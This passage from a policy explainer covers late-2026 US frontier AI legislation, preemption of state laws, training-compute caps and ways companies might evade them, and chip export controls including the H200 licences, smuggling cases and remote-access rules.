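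Court approval would also protect companies. Conner warns that a president who dislikes a company, or has a financial interest in its competitor, could misuse a power to halt models. Anthropic has had reason to want a judge involved since June. In an emergency, a short order followed by a quick hearing seems the better compromise, because a mistaken order lasting a few weeks does less harm than a late one if the risk really is catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days are rather long for that purpose, since the leader typically stays in first place for only slightly longer.

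The rules would also take time. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers would have at least a year from enactment to publish theirs. If the bill became law in March 2027, the first mandatory frameworks could appear as late as March 2028. By comparison, Amodei's essay put a swarm capable of taking over the internet 6 to 12 months away.

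### Signs that a rule is failing

Licensing can protect companies that already hold licences from competition. Suppose, as an illustration, that compliance costs each company $20 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but 40 percent for one with $50 million. Warning signs would include fewer new companies reaching the frontier, start-ups selling themselves to licence holders, and large developers lobbying for thresholds that cover smaller rivals.

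The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this problem because the expensive duties begin only once a company is large. A charter would be a heavier burden on newcomers, which would need one before they could operate. Jayapal's framework would also hurt some incumbents. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, so Google would have to split up. The framework might therefore weaken today's leaders and still make them hard to replace.

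A regulator can also come to serve the companies it oversees. Signs of this would include auditors who never find a serious fault or who depend on one client, and officials who approve every application and then join the applicants. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and the evaluators could certify themselves. Critics quoted in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) expect these rules to reward the cheapest and least demanding checks.

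The FRONTIER Act would require verification organisations to prove their independence from the industry. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had warned the developer and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives the organisation a reason to report problems, since it could go out of business if it stayed silent. If a regulator favoured the president's friends, unexplained differences between companies in approval times would be better evidence of it than audit reports.

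Hidden internal use would show up in a public model suddenly far better than the last one, in computing bills too large for the models a company has announced, or in an incident involving a model nobody had heard of. Employees would usually notice it first. Bullock criticised an earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte for protecting only employees who report a breach of federal law, because dangerous AI development can be legal.

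If a duty depends on where a model is trained, a developer can also avoid it by training elsewhere, and the sign would be new data centres and research teams abroad. If the duty depends on where customers are, the developer can avoid it only by giving up that market, and the sign would be a product that is missing or late in one country. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that operate in American interstate or foreign commerce, wherever they train their models.

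### When federal law replaces state law

A weak federal law can leave developers with fewer duties than before if it *preempts*, or overrides, stronger state laws. Anyone can check for this before the law takes effect by comparing the duties it removes with those it adds.

Congress has been moving towards narrower preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock called the draft's federal framework the best yet proposed but thought the preemption made the draft harmful overall.

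The FRONTIER Act replaced that draft's safety provisions in July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, called it the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Otherwise California's duties might lapse before the federal ones began.

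Anthropic's draft would override state law in the same three areas. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, the company had said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that position only if its own rules count as strong. Bullock found them "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. After several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

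On 19 November Trahan proposed *floor preemption*, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stay in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the industry's objection that companies need a single national standard. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but the estimate depends on its own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

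Its president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a panel in December, saying that inconsistent rules weigh most heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a real problem for rules on everyday AI products, but it matters much less for frontier safety laws, which impose their main duties on a handful of very large developers that can afford to comply with several states' rules. For these developers, the main advantage of a federal law is that the Commerce Department has greater capacity to write and enforce detailed rules.

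### Which competitors these rules can reach

Domestic rules can bind foreign companies that want domestic customers. The European act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, including American and Chinese ones. A Chinese company that sold a large enough model in the United States would probably fall under the FRONTIER Act too. That act would not cover the Chinese government or a laboratory that served only Chinese customers.

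These laws often exempt the home government as well. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the EU AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses. A law can therefore slow competition between OpenAI and Anthropic while leaving the National Security Agency free to use their models for hacking.

Model weights that anyone can download are another gap. A regulator can fine the developer and order American hosting companies to remove the files, but it can't delete copies on private computers. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a rule on selling models reaches their cloud services better than the models themselves. An American company that substantially retrained such a model might become a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, which counts the original training compute as well as the compute used in retraining.

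Opponents of American AI rules argue that the rules would give China the lead. Obernolte replies that his bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. This answers the fear that regulation would burden the whole American AI industry. It is a weaker answer to concerns about the frontier, because the few developers that a narrow law covers are the ones that hold the lead.

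How much a duty shrinks the American lead depends on what it delays. If a test holds back each public release by 60 days, American laboratories can keep working in the meantime, and Chinese developers have to wait 60 days longer before they can distil the new model. A repeated wait before internal use would shrink the lead more, though Chinese developers that depend on American progress would also slow down somewhat. Disclosure and audits need not delay anything. Lawmakers who worry about China therefore have little reason to reject every duty, but they have reason to ask how often a waiting period would apply.

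### Washington after the midterms

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to make their models safe. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. Their majorities take over in January, when pending bills expire, so Trahan will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes.

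Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans there. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, that is 31 more votes than they have in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

Some Republicans might support a narrower bill. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has worked with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to draft one on catastrophic risks. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members from both parties. Trump has so far preferred what he calls "self-policing", and the task force he created in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

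States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and some Republicans also want state rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia has since won a seat in that senate and plans to bring the bill back in 2027. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override much of his bill, while Trahan's revision would let Utah keep any part stricter than the federal law.

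## Caps on training compute

A compute cap limits the computing power used to train a model, however safe the developer thinks the model is. A regulator can enforce it by measuring compute, whereas most of the duties described so far depend on someone judging whether a model is dangerous.

A cap on a single training run is measured in total arithmetic operations (*FLOP*), and a cap on the capacity one actor holds is measured in operations per second. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives an example capacity cap of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough for five H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A run cap lets a company own a million chips as long as it doesn't use too much of their computing power to train one model. A capacity cap limits everything the company does with its chips, including training with methods nobody has invented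 yet and harmless work such as answering customers.

### Counting the operations

The number of operations in a training run is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

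A regulator can check the training compute a developer reports against its hardware. An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days therefore takes about 32,000 chips.

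Chips are much easier to track than research. A new training method may exist only in a few people's heads, and they can explain it to a competitor in conversation. Advanced chips are expensive objects that come from very few factories and use a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

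### How better algorithms weaken a cap

Barnett estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 32,000 chips running for 90 days today would take about 3,600 chips running for 90 days in two years. A cap fixed at 10²⁶ operations would by then allow a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train with today's methods.

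Other estimates differ a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), direct comparisons between models of similar ability gave reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. The researchers had few data points and consider the method quite unreliable.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Chips needed after two years | Cap that would forbid the same capability |
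|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 3,600 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 900 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 320 | 10²⁴ |

If Congress scheduled the cap to fall threefold a year but algorithms improved tenfold a year, the cap would be 11 times too high after two years. Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch to the transformer design that nearly all language models now use. A regulator that tests new models and adjusts the cap would therefore work better than a fixed schedule. The FRONTIER Act's reporting threshold would be a poor template because officials could only raise it.

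A fixed cap on training compute would slow AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, or almost four doublings a year. With training compute frozen, algorithms alone would provide about one and a half doublings a year.

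A cap on training compute might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of spending on compute, so in the model, slower growth in compute means proportionally slower growth in AI capabilities. But the model excludes by assumption the case that most worries supporters of pacing, in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips.

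Barnett's evidence suggests the opposite. He catalogued 36 innovations in two leading open models and estimated how much hardware was needed to develop each. A cap of only eight H100s per actor would still have allowed about half of them. His figures come from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and most of the later testing at larger scale, so the real requirements were probably higher. These requirements are also rising quickly. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s, and a moderately strict cap would slow research more than it would have in the past.

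### One country's cap or several countries'

Like other domestic duties, a national cap applies to every firm under that government's jurisdiction, so it directly affects the commercial race. A US cap would also have to cover American companies' training abroad, or they could avoid it by renting chips in another country.

A US cap on training compute doesn't stop foreign developers from scaling up. Suppose the United States caps runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest Chinese run is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (an invented figure) but growing fivefold a year. The Chinese developer reaches the American cap after a year and passes it soon afterwards. It may take longer if it lacks the chips or has relied on following American developers to make progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, count that reliance as an argument for starting in the United States.

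A multinational cap can reach both races, but only to the extent that the parties can check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, mainly by its cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since one with 1,000 has chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, though intelligence agencies may see more than researchers can.

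A hidden site with 10,000 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or slightly more than 10²⁶ in a year. A patient violator could therefore break a cap of 10²⁶ operations from a building near the limit of what satellites can detect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 32,000 chips to train today will take fewer than 10,000 about 13 months from now. Lowering the cap as algorithms improve keeps the same capability forbidden, but violations then need fewer chips and are harder to find.

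### Proposals for absolute caps

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals for international limits on the compute used in a single training run. *Chapter 8* (2025) of physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* and Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* propose the same limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block runs above a much lower limit. The strictest limit is in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

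| Proposal | Largest permitted run | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 320,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 320,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | 320 |

These limits differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much compute dangerous AI requires. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives that uncertainty as a reason to set a low limit. Its limit is below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so it would have banned a model that people have been freely downloading since 2024.

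Aguirre and Miotti would both require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations and limit the speed of the hardware. Aguirre's limit is 10²⁰ operations a second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s, and Miotti's is 10¹⁹. At 40 percent utilisation, hardware at Miotti's limit would take almost eight years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, so in practice the speed limit would stop a developer long before the cap on the run did. The same run would take about nine and a half months at Aguirre's limit.

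### Proposals for a share of compute

Two recent American proposals, both from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results produced with the safety compute. A company that used this compute to build better models would therefore be giving its discoveries to competitors.

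*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. An independent auditor would check the result before publication. In the paper's example disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers.

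Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, a period when AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. They think this delay is too short to solve the problem, and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also allows more of that research as a company buys chips. If a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute but triples its total compute every year, it will be doing as much capabilities research as before in about 16 months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep reducing the share or limit total compute as well.

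The leading companies have asked for limits other than compute caps. Anthropic asked for a waiting period, and on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI's proposal addresses the real concern more directly than a compute cap does, but a regulator would have to measure intelligence above the human level to enforce it.

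### Ways around a cap

The simplest way to evade a cap is to split a run, so that a company trains a model to just under the cap and a subsidiary continues training it under a new name. A rule can prevent this by counting all the compute used to train a model and the models it was built from. MIRI's draft also limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. Splitting would show up because the company's chips would have done far more work than its declared runs could account for. Unclear accounting rules make such evasion easier, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*.

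Distillation gives a small model some of a large model's ability without requiring as much training compute. A cap prevents developers from training new, larger models to distill from, but they can still use existing ones. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to MIRI's draft. A regulator might detect distillation by finding accounts that buy enormous numbers of answers, or a model that scores much better than others with the same declared compute. However, an algorithmic breakthrough could also produce such a score.

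The computing used in *reinforcement learning*, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, is harder to count. Most of it can go into the attempts, which look like ordinary use of a finished model. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from one takes about 6. If the model writes 20 tokens for every one it learns from, the attempts take about 40 operations per parameter for every 6 used in learning. A cap that counted only the learning would then miss about 87 percent of the computing.

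Larsen and Dean's log would include these attempts and any customer conversations the company later trains on. Without such a log, a warning sign would be a company running its models far more than it needs to serve its customers.

A developer can also use more compute when running a model, for instance by letting it work on each question for longer. A cap on training doesn't limit this, but a cap on computing capacity does. A model whose test scores rise steeply with the money spent on each answer would be a sign that a developer is doing this.

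Companies might spread one training run over many small data centres. Chips in a run normally need very fast connections, but newer methods work with slower ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that distributed training could become a major problem for any attempt to govern compute. Thirty-two sites with 1,000 chips each could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days, or somewhat longer with slow connections, and each site would be too small for satellites to identify reliably. Inspectors would have to look for chip purchases by related companies and for heavy, regular traffic between the sites.

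A company can obey a cap on training compute while stockpiling chips to use when the cap ends. Its chip purchases would keep growing although its permitted runs didn't, and its disclosures would show more and more hardware sitting idle or doing work of little value.

### Storing up a surge

A broader objection related to stockpiling is that a cap could make AI development more dangerous once the cap ends. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. The deal holds back software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed,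 an explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute could take two weeks in 2033, or about a day in 2040.

A cap on runs has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a company triples its stock of chips every year and the cap lasts three years, it can start a run 27 times larger on the day the cap ends. A capacity cap mostly avoids this because the company never gets the extra chips.

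Forethought therefore prefers to stop hardware growth first and let software improve slowly. Governments could allow more data centres later, but owners would fight hard against destroying existing ones. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project accepts that a version of its plan that mainly limits compute could address the objection and would be easier to enforce.

Limiting hardware first also has drawbacks. Forethought thinks that progress through larger models is probably safer, because developers can let them reason in plain language, while smaller models might have to use more efficient internal codes that people can't follow. Secret projects can also obtain software more easily than data centres.

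A government could reduce the surge by lifting its run cap gradually. If the cap doubled every three months, the company with 27 times the chips would have to wait about 14 months to use them all in one run. This works only if the government decides when the cap ends. If a court struck the cap down or a treaty partner withdrew, the whole limit would disappear at once.

### Whether a cap protects the leaders

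Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any slowdown to avoid putting cautious laboratories at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies. A cap might concentrate power by freezing today's ranking, depending on what it limits. A uniform cap on the compute used in each training run tends to narrow the gap between competitors, because the leaders have to stop at the limit while followers catch up. But the leaders keep their better algorithms and any larger models they trained before the cap.

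A cap on shares does more to preserve the companies' ranking. If every company may spend 15 percent of its compute on capabilities research, a company with twice as many chips as a rival can do twice as much research. A capacity cap has the same effect if each company's limit is based on what it already owns, but not if every company gets the same limit.

States face this problem too. In *AI 2040*, by Forethought's account, the United States has 80 percent of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent. Forethought worries that China would then have a much better chance of winning a race if the deal failed. Freezing the original shares would avoid that, but China would have to accept a tenfold disadvantage for as long as the agreement lasted. Governments have to settle these shares when they negotiate a capacity cap, but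 can postpone the question if they agree on a uniform cap on training runs.

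## Export controls on chips

A state and its allies can use export controls to make a rival's progress slower and more expensive if they control the supply of something the rival can't make for itself. Unlike an agreed cap on computing power, export controls don't need the rival's consent.

Advanced AI chips are suited to export controls because very few companies can produce them. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on sale. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. The US government can give orders to Nvidia and AMD directly. It can also put pressure on TSMC and ASML, because their products depend on American technology, over which it claims authority anywhere in the world.

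A Chinese laboratory that can't legally buy the best Nvidia chips can still use weaker ones, pay a smuggler or rent computing power abroad. All of these take extra money or time, so in practice the controls hinder the laboratory's work more than they prevent it.

### Chips and the machines that make them

American rules measure a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Rules issued in October 2023 require a licence to sell China any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A second test, based on performance per unit of chip area, stops sellers from getting around the limit with several smaller chips.

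Chip designers can also use a threshold to work out what they may still sell. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. The H20 was useful for running finished models. In April 2025 the US government banned its export too, but reversed the ban within months.

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips, because China could otherwise respond by making its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has said the controls aim to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The same rule extended American jurisdiction to more goods made outside the United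 States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect than controls on chips. A chip ban applies to the next shipment, but a factory keeps producing with the machines it already has. The controls hinder it when it tries to expand, move to a newer process or repair a machine without the supplier's help.

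A Chinese designer might also order chips from a foreign factory in another company's name. BIS tightened its rules against this in November 2026. Factories and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized", so the rule will immediately disrupt those BIS hasn't already approved.

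### The H200 licences

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Trump announced in a post that "25% will be paid to the United States of America" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed*, 2026).

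The companies then applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, nearly all H200s or comparable AMD chips. Lau and colleagues note that none had shipped by then. An Nvidia spokesperson said in November that the company had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", which suggests that some were delivered after May, but the records don't show how many.

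Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that even after Washington had allowed sales of H200s to Chinese companies, the Chinese government required those companies to get permission to buy them.

If one developer had obtained all 880,000 approved chips and could have used them together, it could have finished a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 3.3 days. This assumes that the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H200s at 40 percent utilisation.

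No single buyer could have done that, because the licences divided the chips among about two dozen companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists approvals of up to 75,000 chips at a time, including 75,000 from Nvidia and about as many from AMD for ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The table treats AMD's chips as equal to H200s.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Time to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations |
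|---|---|---|
| All buyers together | 879,868 | 3.3 days |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 19 days |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 | 19 days |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 39 days |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 67 days |
| BYD | 4,000 | about 2 years |

Even these times are optimistic. Tencent and ByteDance would find it hard to combine Nvidia and AMD chips in one run, because the two use different software. The chips would also arrive in batches and go to different data centres, and the companies would need many of them to serve customers. Still, 75,000 chips are more than twice the number needed to finish such a run in 90 days, so several Chinese companies could have trained very large models.

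By a rough calculation, the approved sales might have cut the American advantage in computing power from about sixteenfold to about ninefold. The figures given earlier put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at about 20 million and American computing power at about 16 times China's. If the two countries held all the chips, and every chip were equally fast, China would have about 1.2 million, and the sales would have increased that by about three-quarters. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because other countries own chips too and the newest ones are much faster than an H200.

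### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Governments can also restrict sales to particular buyers. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American goods to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it says work with China's military, but being listed there didn't prevent companies from getting chips. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD all received approvals and are on the Pentagon's 2026 list, though some approved buyers were added only after they got their licences.

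A list of restricted companies does little to stop a company that officials don't know about. The House committee says some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for smuggling. Freedom Bunker names two such companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, and reports that New York Times journalists found empty offices at their addresses.

Officials can also be slow to add a company they already suspect to the Entity List. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after Megaspeed resisted inspection of some of its chips, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Commerce Department didn't add Megaspeed and six other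 Southeast Asian companies to the list until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang says Nvidia is still investigating but has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

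In November 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators read that statement back to him at a hearing on 3 December 2026 (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* describes the exchange). He accepted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass through several owners. If he is right, checking the first buyer is not enough to prevent smuggling.

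Export controls are hard to enforce once chips have been sold abroad. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

### Renting chips abroad

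A Chinese company can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting access to them in Malaysia. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider sends no chip or software to the customer. On 16 November 2026, it released an interim rule on such *remote access*, which took effect three days later.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months, but would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Access below this threshold is therefore enough for ordinary business and quite serious research,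 but not for training a frontier model.

A customer can't avoid the limit by dividing a training run among several sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they share workloads. It also covers a company from another country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, the rule treats the chip supplier as knowing that a licence is necessary. Suppliers therefore have a reason to ask questions they could previously avoid.

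National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for restricted customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, which BIS will decide on case by case. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, which could help online shops and social media companies.

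The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless an American company will use them and meets reporting requirements. For the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, BIS will presume approval of most applications, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The rule also loosens controls by formally rescinding the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of model weights. BIS had already said it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, so little changes immediately, but the United States has given up a ready-made control on exporting models.

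A court may have to decide whether BIS had the power to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had supported a bill to give it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The firm also sees signs of disagreement inside the government, because BIS's announcement describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council.

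### Checking where a chip is

A location check would help officials detect when a chip has left the country where its buyer said it would stay. One method is to send the chip a coded question and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because a poor connection could also cause it.

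Nvidia and other companies in an industry group used to say that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can record chip locations for government audits, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that the software would still work if a smuggler tampered with it or disconnected the chip.

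Location checks also can't detect remote rental. A chip in Kuala Lumpur rented to a developer in Beijing would pass every check, so officials would still need the data centre's customer records. Chips bought before any tracking requirement may also lack the necessary software.

### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may soon write much of this into law. In 2025 Nvidia, with support from the White House, persuaded lawmakers to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have let American companies buy advanced chips before sellers could offer them to China. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored it, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it.

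Banks got a successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version of the next defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, agreed on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang, to include it and two related bills in the final package. Eastland reports that Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed.

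- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools by companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Officials would negotiate with allies first and then impose the controls on foreign companies.

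Lawmakers had also circulated language from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act, but Scott approved only the other three. Lawmakers also softened the MATCH Act, which will require toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work.

The restrictions aren't law yet because Congress still has to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland writes that the AI OVERWATCH Act targets chips more advanced than the H200, so it might still let the administration license H200s. Lau and colleagues describe an updated version in November that would permanently ban the most advanced chips, so the length of the ban may have changed in negotiations.

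### How much the controls have slowed China

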